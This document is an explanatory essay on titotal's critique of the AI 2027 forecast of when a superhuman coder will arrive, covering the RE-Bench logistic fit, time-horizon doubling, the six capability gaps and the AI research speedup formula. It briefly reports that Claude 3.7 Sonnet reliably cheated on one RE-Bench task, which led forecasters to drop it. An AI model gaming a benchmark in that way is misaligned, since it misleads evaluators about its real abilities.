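# titotal's critique of AI 2027's benchmarks-and-gaps forecast and its assumptions about AI research speedups

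## The AI 2027 coding forecast and titotal's review of it

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, released in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over the coding work at the leading AI company in March 2027, and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) follows within about a year. One of several research supplements to the story estimates when AI will take over the coding work. Its authors are Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario; Nikola Jurkovic of Harvard University, then a part-time intern at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems; and FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed the views of three professional forecasters.

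The target in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) is a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The definition covers only coding, so an AI that excels at implementing experiments but can't judge which ones are worth running could still qualify. Lifland and Jurkovic chose this milestone because they expect AI research to accelerate a lot once AI reaches it.

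The scenario's dates did not come from this forecast. In an August 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that the timelines work came late in the project, when moving the story's events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. He described the supplement as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading and readers took it seriously. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) examined the forecast's write-up and roughly 300 lines of code to see what the model assumes, what evidence supports those assumptions, and whether the code does what the write-up describes. As in physics, he expects a model to have a strong conceptual justification or a good match with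 existing data before people base decisions on it. He says he is not an AI expert, and Lifland checked his draft for factual errors.

### Units and sampling

The forecast relies heavily on METR's measure of how long a task an AI can complete, based on the time a skilled human needs for it. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take such a person an hour. These are working hours, so a one-month task means 160 hours. The forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025.

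The doubling time is how long the time horizon takes to double. In METR's data, it was about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and about three and a half months from 2024 onward, though the second figure is based on only a few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a median of 4.5 months.

In AI 2027's benchmarks-and-gaps forecast, AI speeds up its own development, so a later calendar month can bring more progress than an earlier one. The forecast therefore estimates most steps in 2024-months. One 2024-month is the amount of AI progress made in a month at the 2024 rate. A step of twelve 2024-months takes a year at the 2024 pace and eight months at one and a half times that pace.

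Most of the inputs are ranges. The forecaster gives an interval that should contain the true value with 80% probability, and the simulation draws a value from a lognormal distribution whose 10th and 90th percentiles are the ends of that interval. (A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows a bell curve.) The median is then the geometric mean of the two ends, which is the square root of their product. For example, Lifland gave 1 to 48 months for making a capable AI fast and cheap enough, so his median is the square root of 48, or about 6.9 months, far below the midpoint of the interval. The average is about 22 months because the distribution has a long upper tail.

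Each run of the simulation draws one value per input and produces one arrival date. The forecast is the distribution of dates over thousands of runs. Lifland and Jurkovic give the draws for the different gaps a correlation of 0.7, because they expect that if one ability turns out to be hard to acquire, the others probably will too.

titotal mostly ran the model on median inputs instead of sampling, because he thought a run with every input at its best guess should look reasonable. He later added the caveat that the median of the sum of two lognormal quantities is larger than the sum of their medians, so a total built from medians is too small.

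Lifland and his colleagues eventually checked this shortcut for their first method and found that it hardly changes the arrival date. They explain that the main quantity in that method is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, and the median of that product is slightly below the product of the medians. Their check doesn't apply to the second method, which adds up a series of gaps, the case in titotal's caveat. The correlation reduces the error, since medians of perfectly correlated draws would add exactly, but a date for the second method calculated from medians alone is still probably somewhat early.

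### The two methods

The first method, time-horizon extension, starts from the 15-minute horizon and extends the doubling trend to the task length a superhuman coder would need to handle. Lifland put that length at ten years and Jurkovic at a month and a half. The method then adds a few months for making the AI cheap and fast, and shortens the total to account for AI's help with research.

The second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from a later point, the date when AI saturates RE-Bench. RE-Bench is a METR benchmark of AI research engineering tasks, such as writing scripts to train models or making code run faster, on which a reference solution scores 1.0. Lifland and Jurkovic count it as saturated when an AI averages 1.5, which is roughly what they think the best human would score with eight hours per task. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. Each forecaster gives a range of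 dates for saturation, and every run of the simulation draws one.

An AI at that level would still be well short of a superhuman coder. RE-Bench tasks need little background knowledge and come with a scoring function that the AI can consult as it works. The rest of the pipeline lists the abilities such an AI would lack and estimates how many 2024-months each would take to acquire.

The first step extends the AI's time horizon from a few hours at saturation to software projects that take a human about a month. In these projects, the AI changes up to 10,000 lines of code, with clear instructions and automated tests to guide it. The simulation calculates how long this step takes much as the first method does, from a doubling time and a chance that successive doublings get faster. Task length here is the time a top expert would need, unlike in METR's data, so a one-hour task in the second method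 is harder than a one-hour task in METR's. The forecasters only explained this difference in December 2025.

Six more gaps follow. The AI has to handle codebases of more than 500,000 lines, then work from a vague description without tests, then manage several projects that interact. After that it must do the exact projects that AI companies pursue, and do them at the speed and cost in the definition of a superhuman coder. The last gap allows for anything the forecasters failed to think of. Each milestone keeps the previous one's demands and adds another, so AI must cross the gaps in order and the simulation can add up the months each gap takes.

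That sum is in 2024-months, which the simulation then converts into calendar time. It moves forward a day at a time, and each day brings more progress as AI contributes more to research. Lifland and Jurkovic attribute half of the progress in 2024 to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and they apply AI's speedup only to the algorithmic half. They also assume that investment and hiring can't keep growing at the present rate. If no superhuman coder exists by about 2028, the simulation therefore slows the human contribution to research by a factor of two, and it slows growth in computing power by the same factor from 2029.

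Finally, the simulation subtracts the lead that a company's internal models have over its public ones, because the benchmark data come from public models and the forecast is about internal ones. The interval for this lead is a week to six months, with a median of 1.2 months, so it matters little compared with everything else.

These were the results in April 2025, as medians with 80% intervals:

| Forecaster | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps | All things considered |
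|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | no forecast | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The last column gives each forecaster's judgement after allowing for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics. titotal set it aside because the authors did not publish how they reached it.

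All three rows in the benchmarks-and-gaps column come from the same pipeline, so the five-year difference between Jurkovic's and FutureSearch's forecasts comes entirely from their inputs. A story set in 2027 is also compatible with the table's medians of 2028 and 2032, because distributions with a long upper tail peak before their median, and 2027 was among the most likely single years in every model-based forecast.

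### Order of events

In an update to the forecast dated 7 May 2025, Lifland moved his median for the second method to 2030, but the update didn't appear on the website until 8 June. titotal had written most of his review by then, so the review, which came out on 19 June, deals mainly with the April version.

Lifland first replied in a comment, writing also on behalf of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027. He conceded several mistakes and awarded titotal $500 under the project's bounty scheme for finding errors. He originally wrote that the critique would not change the authors' overall median significantly, but later edited the comment to say that a significant change was plausible. A long point-by-point response followed in December 2025, and on 31 December the group published a replacement model without an RE-Bench step. Lifland told AXRP that a lot less work had gone into the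 original model than into the replacement.

The authors already had the replacement in mind when they wrote the December response. They spent most of it on the first method and responded only briefly to criticism of the second.

### Which method deserves more weight

That left the second method with little defence, even though Lifland trusted it more. In the May 2025 update he gave it "significantly more weight", for a sensible reason. METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the only way to account for this in the first method is to require a longer time horizon. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six months of real work would be enough, but he required ten years on METR's tasks, largely to cover the difference. The second method splits that single adjustment into separate gaps, each with its own estimate. According to titotal, when critics challenged the first method, the forecasters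 pointed to the second, where the disputed assumptions matter less.

He doesn't accept this defence. He thinks the second method is in many ways worse than the first, because a more complicated model needs a justification for its added complexity and this one lacks it. Without that justification, a model may overfit or have its builder's preferred answer built into it. The second method also reuses the time-horizon calculation and the research speedup from the first, so any flaws in those carry over, though the added constants dilute them. By his count, the full version of the first method has nine parameters and the second adds about five more, while METR's trend consists of 11 data points.

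The forecasters chose most of the parameters by judgement and didn't fit them to the 11 points, so overfitting isn't quite the right charge. The worry that their existing beliefs shaped the parameters is much stronger. With that many judgement calls, someone who already expects superhuman coders in 2028 can arrive at 2028 without noticing how. Lifland came close to conceding this in the discussion that followed the review. He said he had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent, and he agreed that so many free parameters are a reason for distrust. But he also said that the modelling had changed his own views, and that Kokotajlo had shifted to 2028 in significant part because of it. Those changes would be strange if the model only reflected what they already thought.

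Lifland defends the forecast's complexity by arguing that forecasters who leave a factor out will still adjust for it by intuition, where nobody else can see or dispute the adjustment. This is a good argument for publishing the gaps, but a weaker one for believing the resulting date, because writing a guess down as a parameter doesn't make it better informed. The second method deserves its extra weight only if its added steps bring in evidence that the first method lacks, and the obvious candidate is the RE-Bench data.

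## Predicting when AI would master RE-Bench

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine learning problems, each with starting code that works but leaves a lot of room for improvement. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of a forecasting survey, METR scales scores so that the starting code gets 0 and the human experts' reference solution gets 1, then averages them across the tasks.

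Lifland and Jurkovic used only five of the seven tasks. They dropped one because a model can do well on it by luck. Luck matters here because the best AI scores came from "best-of-K" runs, in which the AI makes many attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one. They dropped another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it, and METR hadn't found a prompt that stopped the cheating.

The median human score was 0.12 after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 with best-of-K, so in early 2025 the best AI was already close to the median human's eight-hour score.

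The forecast's threshold of 1.5 is much more demanding. Only about a tenth of human runs scored above 1.22, and fewer than one in twenty scored above 1.5. The AI must also cost no more per task than a human would. All the later steps start from saturation, so each month of delay in reaching it delays the superhuman coder by about a month.

### A curve with an unknown ceiling

To estimate that date, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the record AI scores over time. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It grows almost exponentially at first, bends when it reaches half its maximum, and then flattens out:

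score(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the steepness and m is the date of the bend. Long before the bend, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the score is roughly L·e^(−km)·e^(kt). Early data can determine k and the product L·e^(−km), but a higher ceiling with a later bend can give the same product. Curves with ceilings of 1 and 10 can therefore fit the early scores about equally well, and they diverge noticeably only once progress starts to slow.

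titotal extracted the scores from the forecasters' graph and let a fitting algorithm choose all three numbers. The best fit had AI already near the maximum possible score. He didn't believe this result. His point was that nobody can find the ceiling from data like these, so it has to come from somewhere else. (He is less careful in his conclusion, where he lists it as a problem that a proper fit would predict no superhuman coder at all.)

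Lifland and Jurkovic drew the ceiling from a bell curve centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and fitted only the rest of the curve. They reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 moves the saturation date by around half a year, which they considered a small effect. titotal replied that a small effect was to be expected, because 1.75 and 2.25 are both well above 1.5, the score that counts as saturation. A curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never reach that score.

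In the forecasters' distribution, a ceiling below 1.5 has only about a 2% chance. But a ceiling slightly above 1.5 also causes long delays, because the curve is nearly flat by the time it reaches 1.5. If the steepness stays the same, climbing from 0.6 to 1.5 takes about 40% longer with a ceiling of 1.67 than with a ceiling of 2.0, and about twice as long with a ceiling of 1.55.

Lifland defended the choice by arguing that a forecaster should set the ceiling at the highest score they think anyone can achieve. He saw no reason to give weight to a curve that levels off at 0.5 when a reference solution already scores 1.0. That is a good reason to reject the unconstrained fit, but it doesn't justify a ceiling of 2.0.

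titotal wrote that the forecasters had "basically no evidence" for 2.0, which is a bit unfair. METR had estimated a ceiling for each task, and Lifland and Jurkovic averaged the midpoints of those estimates to get 1.67. They used this average to check that a score of 1.5 was achievable. For the curve itself they then assumed a ceiling a third of a point higher, with only about a 9% chance of 1.67 or less. Epoch AI gets a somewhat higher average, 1.82, from the task maxima listed in the survey. Both averages are above 1.5, so saturation is probably possible, but both are below 2.0, so the fitted curve probably reaches 1.5 too soon.

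### The date the simulation uses

The ceiling turns out to have no direct effect on the forecast, because the simulation never uses the fitted curve. titotal searched the code and found no function that involves the RE-Bench data. The saturation date comes from a variable called t_sat_ci, an 80% interval that each forecaster typed in:

| Origin of the date | 80% interval for saturation |
|---|---|
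| Logistic fit | Roughly early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland and FutureSearch | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

Lifland had a good reason to make his interval several times wider than the fit's. The fit's interval covers only uncertainty about the ceiling, so it leaves out the possibility that progress doesn't follow a logistic curve. The forecasters warned readers not to treat it as a statement of what they believed.

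Jurkovic's interval is harder to reconcile with the write-up. Next to the table of intervals, Lifland and Jurkovic say they expect the fit to be slightly too fast, because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. That is a reason to move the dates later, but both ends of Jurkovic's interval are earlier than the fit's.

Lifland and FutureSearch used the same interval, so the four-year gap between their median dates for a superhuman coder, 2028 and 2032, comes from other inputs.

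titotal originally called the unused fit "probably the most clear-cut falsehood" in the write-up, because he thought the forecasters had left the saturation date out of their tables and shown it only in a small graph. In fact they had listed the intervals directly below the fit, and he had been looking at a later summary table. He apologised for the word "falsehood" but still thought that readers would come away believing the fit's output went into the simulation.

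In their December 2025 response, Lifland and his colleagues pointed out that the forecasters' dates differ, which would be impossible if everyone had used the fit, and quoted their remark about the fit being too fast. But they accepted that the text hadn't been fully clear, and reported adding a sentence that describes the dates as "informed by but not only derived from" the fit. They also limited their claim about the ceiling to the range they had tested, and added a general disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

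The forecasters have the better case on disclosure, since a careful reader could see that the table and the graph differ. But titotal's finding matters even if no one was misled, because the RE-Bench scores affect the simulation only through the forecasters' intuitions about them.

### Whether judgement may override a fit

Lifland listed this among his most important disagreements with titotal. He strongly favours letting forecasters adjust a quantitative estimate by intuition, and the December response defends doing so when there is reason to think the extrapolation is wrong.

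One commenter on LessWrong, where Lifland had posted his first reply, was not satisfied. They had the admittedly uncharitable impression that the authors had either ignored the technical details or tuned them to fit their intuitions. The commenter gave weight to those intuitions because the authors are competent and have a good record of predictions about AI, but considered them a completely different kind of evidence from a simple, unadjusted extrapolation. The commenter added that someone who chooses both the type of curve and its most sensitive parameters by feel might as well draw the graph by hand.

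Another participant thought this misread the purpose of the forecast. On this view, AI 2027 already had broad reasons to expect fast progress and used the modelling to check that its scenario didn't require a huge break from existing trends. The RE-Bench fit is reasonably good for that purpose, because it shows that saturation in 2026 is compatible with the scores so far if the ceiling is high enough. But this kind of check can't establish whether 2026 is more likely than 2029, and the simulation needs that information.

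titotal's own position has some tension in it. He argues that the fit is worthless and also objects that the forecasters threw it away. If the ceiling is a guess, a date calculated from it is largely a guess too, and replacing it with another guess loses little. The stronger complaint is about transparency. Readers can't tell how far the RE-Bench scores moved either forecaster, so they can't work out how the dates should change when new scores arrive.

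### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best RE-Bench score rose from about 0.6 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 at the end of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved the higher score on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported an average of 1.27 for its next model in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's safety and performance summary. The model was using Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation. On one task, it cut the running time of a fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47, half the reference solution's 94. Google DeepMind gives 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and Epoch AI gives 1.13, so a difference of about 0.1 between two evaluations may mean very little.

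A score of 1.27 is still short of 1.5, and it is unclear whether a later model has closed the gap. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (May 2026) reports no new RE-Bench score and relies on the earlier model's safety results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6, but that is a pass/fail success rate, which can't be converted to the forecast's scale.

AI has kept getting more useful for this kind of work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot from November, people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with an AI's help. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6. A current model may well be able to score 1.5, but a study of people working with AI can't establish that.

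Even without a date for saturation, the scores rule out the unconstrained fit, since AI went well past the level where that curve flattens. They also support Lifland and Jurkovic's view that a rival paper was overly conservative in predicting that AI wouldn't reach a score of 1 until 2027, since AI passed 1 in 2025.

The unused fit has held up fairly well. A logistic curve through 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 at the end of 2025 reaches 1.5 around October 2026 if the ceiling is 2.0, and around February 2027 if it is 1.67. These dates are imprecise because they rest on only two data points, but both are consistent with the fit's original interval. Jurkovic's interval has a median near the start of 2026, which now looks too early. Lifland's interval is so wide that these scores hardly test it.

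Forecasts based on judgement also did well, at least in aggregate. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, 421 people predicted the best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025, and their median answer was 1.1. Two of the AI 2027 authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, also took part. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that RE-Bench was their weakest question relative to other forecasters, and that both expected faster progress than occurred. This is some reason to worry that the group intuitively expects progress on this benchmark too soon, though it is only one question and neither of them chose the intervals in the simulation.

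### Why the forecast had a RE-Bench step

titotal had a more basic objection, which would apply even if the forecasters had predicted saturation perfectly. METR's time-horizon data described the AI of early 2025, so the simulation could have started from there, as the first method does. By starting at saturation instead, the forecasters had to guess the date and then also guess the time horizon, the doubling time and the speedup of AI research at that date. He could see how a RE-Bench score might say something about the time horizon, but not about how quickly it would double.

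In his June reply, Lifland agreed that the model perhaps shouldn't include RE-Bench, and explained that the step was partly left over from a version his team had built before METR published its time-horizon paper. By December, he and his colleagues basically agreed that the step had no point, and blamed its inclusion largely on time pressure.

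## The restarted time horizon and the estimated gaps

Since the simulation starts counting only at saturation, it needs a time horizon and a doubling time for an AI that didn't exist when Lifland and Jurkovic wrote the forecast. For the time horizon, they argued that an AI at saturation should be roughly level with the best human on eight-hour tasks, because they had set saturation at the best human's eight-hour score. Lifland put the AI's success rate on these tasks at 60%. He went above 50% because RE-Bench leaves more room to score below 1.5 than above it, so an AI with uneven skills would have to beat the human on more than half the tasks to reach the same average.

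METR found that requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% shortens the time horizon about fivefold. Lifland guessed a factor of 3.5 for the smaller step from 60% to 80%, which reduces eight hours to roughly two and a half. His interval is 0.5 to 15 hours, with a median of 2.7. Jurkovic's is 0.5 to 12 hours.

The new doubling time has much less support. Its interval is 0.5 to 18 months, with a median of 3 months, compared with 4.5 months in March 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic combined three adjustments by intuition. They shortened the doubling time because doublings may have become faster by then. They widened the interval because METR's trend may not hold for tasks like those in RE-Bench. They then shortened the doubling time again because an AI that follows METR's trend would probably exceed some of the next milestone's requirements before its time horizon was long enough.

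That milestone is a time horizon of 8 to 1,000 hours, with a median of about 89 hours, or a little over two working weeks. Lifland and Jurkovic call it "about 1 month", which would be 160 working hours. In one place they give the interval as 4 to 1,000 hours, which has a median of about 63 hours.

titotal found it odd that both forecasters chose the same threshold here when their thresholds in the first method are about 80 times apart. Most of that difference comes from Lifland's allowance for METR's tidier tasks, which the second method moves into the separate gaps, so the agreement isn't very surprising.

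### Five doublings instead of sixteen

With median inputs, the time horizon has to grow from 2.7 hours to 89, a factor of about 33. That takes five doublings. If growth is exponential, each takes 3 months and the step takes 15 months. If growth is superexponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last:

3 + 2.7 + 2.4 + 2.2 + 2.0 ≈ 12 months

The same switch has a far larger effect in the first method. Lifland's version of that method goes from 15 minutes to ten years, which is 20,000 working hours and about 16 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they take 73 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, they take 37 months, because by the sixteenth doubling the time horizon doubles in under a month. Superexponential growth therefore saves three years in the first method and about three months in the second. (All these figures are in 2024-months.)

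Lifland's May 2025 update shows the same contrast in the full simulation. He made superexponential growth less likely at short time horizons and more likely at long ones. This moved the first method's median five months later and the second method's median one month earlier.

He has since raised his probability of superexponential growth from 45% to about 90%. He told AXRP that the 45% was a compromise between his own expectation that growth would be superexponential and the doubts of others, given how little evidence there was. In the second method, a change of that size would shorten the step by less than two months on average. titotal also concluded that this probability has little effect here, so his long argument against the superexponential curve does little to weaken the forecasters' preferred method.

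Other inputs matter more. The table shows how long the step takes when one input varies across Lifland's range and the others stay at their medians. Growth is exponential in every row except the last.

| Input | Range | Length of the step (2024-months) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time at saturation | 0.5 to 18 months | 2.5 to 91 |
| Threshold | 8 to 1,000 hours | 5 to 26 |
| Time horizon at saturation | 15 hours down to 0.5 | 8 to 22 |
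| Type of growth | Superexponential to subexponential (each doubling takes 10% longer) | 12 to 18 |

The doubling time affects the result more than any other input, and it has the weakest support. It also accounts for most of the spread in Lifland's simulated result for this step, which has a median of 18 months and an 80% interval of 2 to 144 months. The confusion about the threshold has a minor effect by comparison, since a threshold of 63 hours gives 14 months and one of 160 hours gives 18.

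### Whether the restart fits the trend before it

titotal compared the restarted curves with METR's data. In Lifland's median case, saturation comes about 1.8 years after the simulation's starting date. The exponential version of this path looked to titotal as if AI progress would freeze for two years and then carry on as before.

"Freeze" is too strong even if the comparison is fair. Growing from 15 minutes to 2.7 hours takes about three and a half doublings, so over 1.8 years the doubling time is just over six months. Progress would slow down and then double in speed at saturation, which is still a strange prediction.

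In December 2025, Lifland and his colleagues replied that the second method's time horizon is based on top experts, so it isn't comparable with METR's, and that titotal's curve should be perhaps five times higher. They still expected the exponential curve to fit the older data poorly.

But the correction does remove the stall. A task that takes a top expert 2.7 hours counts as about 14 hours on METR's scale. Reaching 14 hours in 1.8 years takes almost six doublings, or one about every 3.7 months. That is between the 4.5-month doubling time of March 2025 and the 3-month doubling time assumed at saturation.

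The level itself is also plausible. When Lifland recorded his AXRP interview, METR's latest 50% time horizon was about 14 hours. Using METR's fivefold ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, that is roughly 3 hours at 80% reliability, a little over two doublings below the horizon AI has at saturation in Lifland's median case.

titotal's objection to the shorter doubling time holds up better. Lifland and Jurkovic reduced it to 3 months partly because growth might be superexponential, but the simulation then uses the reduced figure in every run, including the exponential ones. In an exponential run the doubling time shouldn't change at all. What the forecasters call exponential growth is really growth that speeds up until saturation and then stops speeding up.

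Lifland and his colleagues accepted that this wasn't ideal. They had wanted a single estimate that balanced the two possibilities, because separate estimates would have made the model more complicated. Three months is a reasonable compromise, since the doubling time would be about 2.4 months after six doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 4.5 months without any acceleration.

They also said that keeping the original doubling time would have made little difference, because the time-horizon step plays a fairly small part in the second method. That seems inconsistent with their own estimates. The exponential case takes 23 months instead of 15 at 4.5 months per doubling, and both Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the time-horizon step is the longest of the seven.

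### The six further gaps

After this step, the simulation stops extrapolating and adds estimates. The table gives each forecaster's median in 2024-months, with the 80% interval in brackets. The FutureSearch column combines the views of two forecasters.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering complexity (large codebases) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) |
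| Feedback loops (vague goals, no tests) | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) |
| Parallel projects | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 (0.5 to 3) | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Specialisation (AI companies' own projects) | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 2) | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 (1 to 36) | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) |
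| **Sum of the six medians** | **24.5** | **16.6** | **61.9** |
| Time-horizon step, for comparison | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 (1 to 125) | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) |

The sums are useful for comparing the forecasters, but titotal's caveat about adding medians applies to them. With the simulation's correlation between gaps, Lifland's six gaps have a combined median of roughly 30 months, compared with 24.5 months when their medians are added.

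FutureSearch expects the shortest time-horizon step of the three and by far the largest gaps after it. These gaps are the main reason its median date for a superhuman coder is four years later than Lifland's.

titotal said little about the individual gaps, which he considered outside his expertise. His main concern was that they are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check them. Lifland and Jurkovic partly concede this. They defined each gap by a measurable milestone so that someone could test the prediction eventually, but the benchmarks that would do so don't exist.

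A critic on LessWrong objected to the list of gaps itself, arguing that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires and tend to discover more gaps once AI crosses the ones they had in mind. One of the forecasters replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding, but agreed that the history is a reason for caution, since people once thought an AI would need general intelligence to play chess well. The simulation allows for undiscovered gaps only in a catch-all row, where Lifland's median is less than six months.

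### How the forecasters arrived at the sizes

Lifland based his estimate for engineering complexity on the amount of code involved. Compared with the time-horizon milestone, the AI has to change twice as many lines, in files that are 25 times as long in total. He thought the number of changed lines mattered more, so he treated the combination as a fourfold increase, or two doublings. In METR's tasks, the amount of code grows in proportion to the time horizon, so he used the time horizon's doubling time, which he assumed was 3 months. Two doublings would then take 6 months. He halved this to 3 months because he expected code size to grow faster when nothing else about the task is getting harder. He then divided and multiplied by six to get an interval of 0.5 to 18 months. Jurkovic adopted the same reasoning.

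titotal noticed that the 3 months in this calculation contradict the rest of the model. The median doubling time is already 3 months at saturation, and the AI goes through several more doublings before it gets to this gap. He counted eight, which in the superexponential case would bring the doubling time down to about 1.2 months.

Titotal is right about the inconsistency but overstates its size. The median inputs give five doublings, which shorten the doubling time from 3 months to about 1.8 (3 × 0.9⁵). Lifland's method then produces a gap of about 1.7 months instead of 3. The correction applies only to superexponential runs, since the doubling time stays at 3 months in exponential ones. It makes the superhuman coder arrive slightly earlier, so it doesn't support titotal's argument that the forecast is too aggressive. Lifland and his colleagues replied that titotal might be right and that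 their replacement model no longer estimates separate gaps.

The feedback-loop gap has a larger effect and rests on looser reasoning. AI gets some of its RE-Bench score from best-of-K, which means making several attempts and keeping the best one. This works only when something can score the attempts. Lifland guessed that losing this kind of feedback would set progress back by 1 to 18 months. He thought that losing it was only 5 to 50% of the way to working on tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so he scaled the figure up. He then reduced the result to 10 to 50% of its size, reasoning that an AI that can handle huge coding projects must already cope with poor feedback.

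He had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, combine the three ranges, and it returned roughly 0.8 to 45 months. The write-up gives the scaling factor as 2 to 10, but 5% corresponds to a factor of 20. With 2 to 20, the three ranges combine to exactly the published interval, so the 10 is probably a typo. The arithmetic is sound, but all three input ranges are guesses.

Jurkovic's median estimate for the same gap, 3 months, is harder to defend because it is lower than his own evidence suggests. He estimated that best-of-K is worth 4 to 8 months and covers about a third of the gap, which makes the whole gap 12 to 24 months. He expected the earlier milestones to close half of it, leaving 6 to 12 months. As a check, he looked at how far AI's performance on METR's messier tasks lags behind its performance on tidier ones, and found a lag of 15 months for tasks under an hour and 7 months for longer tasks. He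 says that training on easily checked tasks may carry over to other work, but he uses this to justify a lower bottom end for his interval. Because the simulation takes the geometric mean of the two ends as the median, lowering the bottom end also lowers the median.

### FutureSearch's case for larger gaps

FutureSearch's disagreement is useful because it comes from people who like the method. In *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* (2025), Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch calls the approach clever and roughly agrees with the saturation step, but he thinks four of the gaps are much too small. FutureSearch's estimates exceed the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians by 8 months for engineering complexity, 14 for feedback loops, 7 for cost and speed, and 10 for anything else.

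On engineering complexity, Schwarz doubts that a trend from small programs is good evidence about changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000, which he sees as a different kind of work. If AI needs new training methods for it, companies may have to generate artificial examples of good large changes, which could take a long time to get right. Lifland's calculation accounts for this possibility only through the width of its interval.

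The biggest disagreement is about feedback loops. AI companies train their systems with feedback from human raters, models that imitate those raters, or automatic tests, and vague projects lasting months offer little of any of these. If a task takes a person six months, Schwarz finds it hard to imagine researchers taking much less time than that to build an AI that can do it, because they might need six months just to produce the training data or check the results. But this argument only supports a gap of about six months, which is already Lifland's median. A gap of 18 months would require several such rounds, one after another.

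The dispute about cost and speed is mostly about which price trend will continue. The AI has to become 30 times cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance typically fell 50-fold a year, or 200-fold a year for trends starting in 2024. A 30-fold reduction takes about ten months at the first rate and just under eight at the second, which is close to Lifland's estimate of 6.9 months. Schwarz expects a rate closer to tenfold a year, which would take about 18 months. FutureSearch's median of 13.5 months is between the ten-month and 18-month figures.

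Schwarz's main candidate for the last gap is communication among AI agents. Even when a human sets the goal, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, divide up the work and fit the results together. This could plausibly cause delay, though it overlaps with the gap for parallel projects. FutureSearch's reasoning for the last gap, given in the forecast's appendix, is word for word the same as its reasoning for feedback loops. FutureSearch may therefore have counted some of the same difficulty twice, and the two gaps together come to 33 months, more than half of its total.

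Another discrepancy, in FutureSearch's estimates, may have had the opposite effect. The simulation requires the median for each of the six gaps to be the geometric mean of its interval's ends. Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians meet this requirement, but most of FutureSearch's do not. The ends of FutureSearch's feedback-loop interval, 1.7 and 58 months, have a geometric mean of 9.9, far below the stated median of 18.3. Over all six gaps, the medians implied by the intervals add up to 46 months, while the stated medians add up to 62. If the simulation used only the intervals, FutureSearch's published median of 2032 is earlier than its forecasters' stated medians would have produced.

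## How much AI speeds up its own development before superhuman coders

The time-horizon step and the six gaps add up to a number of 2024-months. The calendar time they take depends on how much AI helps with AI research along the way. Lifland and Jurkovic express this help as a progress multiplier, where 2 means that AI makes algorithmic progress twice as fast.

### The formula

The simulation recalculates the multiplier, v, for every day it moves forward:

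v = m₀ × (m_f / m₀)^(p / p_f)

Here m₀ is the multiplier at the start, m_f is the multiplier once a superhuman coder exists, p is the progress made so far and p_f is the total progress needed, both in 2024-months. As p grows from zero to p_f, the multiplier climbs from m₀ to m_f, rising by the same percentage with each 2024-month of progress. The simulation then averages v with the growth rate of computing power, which stays at 1 because AI doesn't speed up that half:

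total rate = (v + 1) / 2

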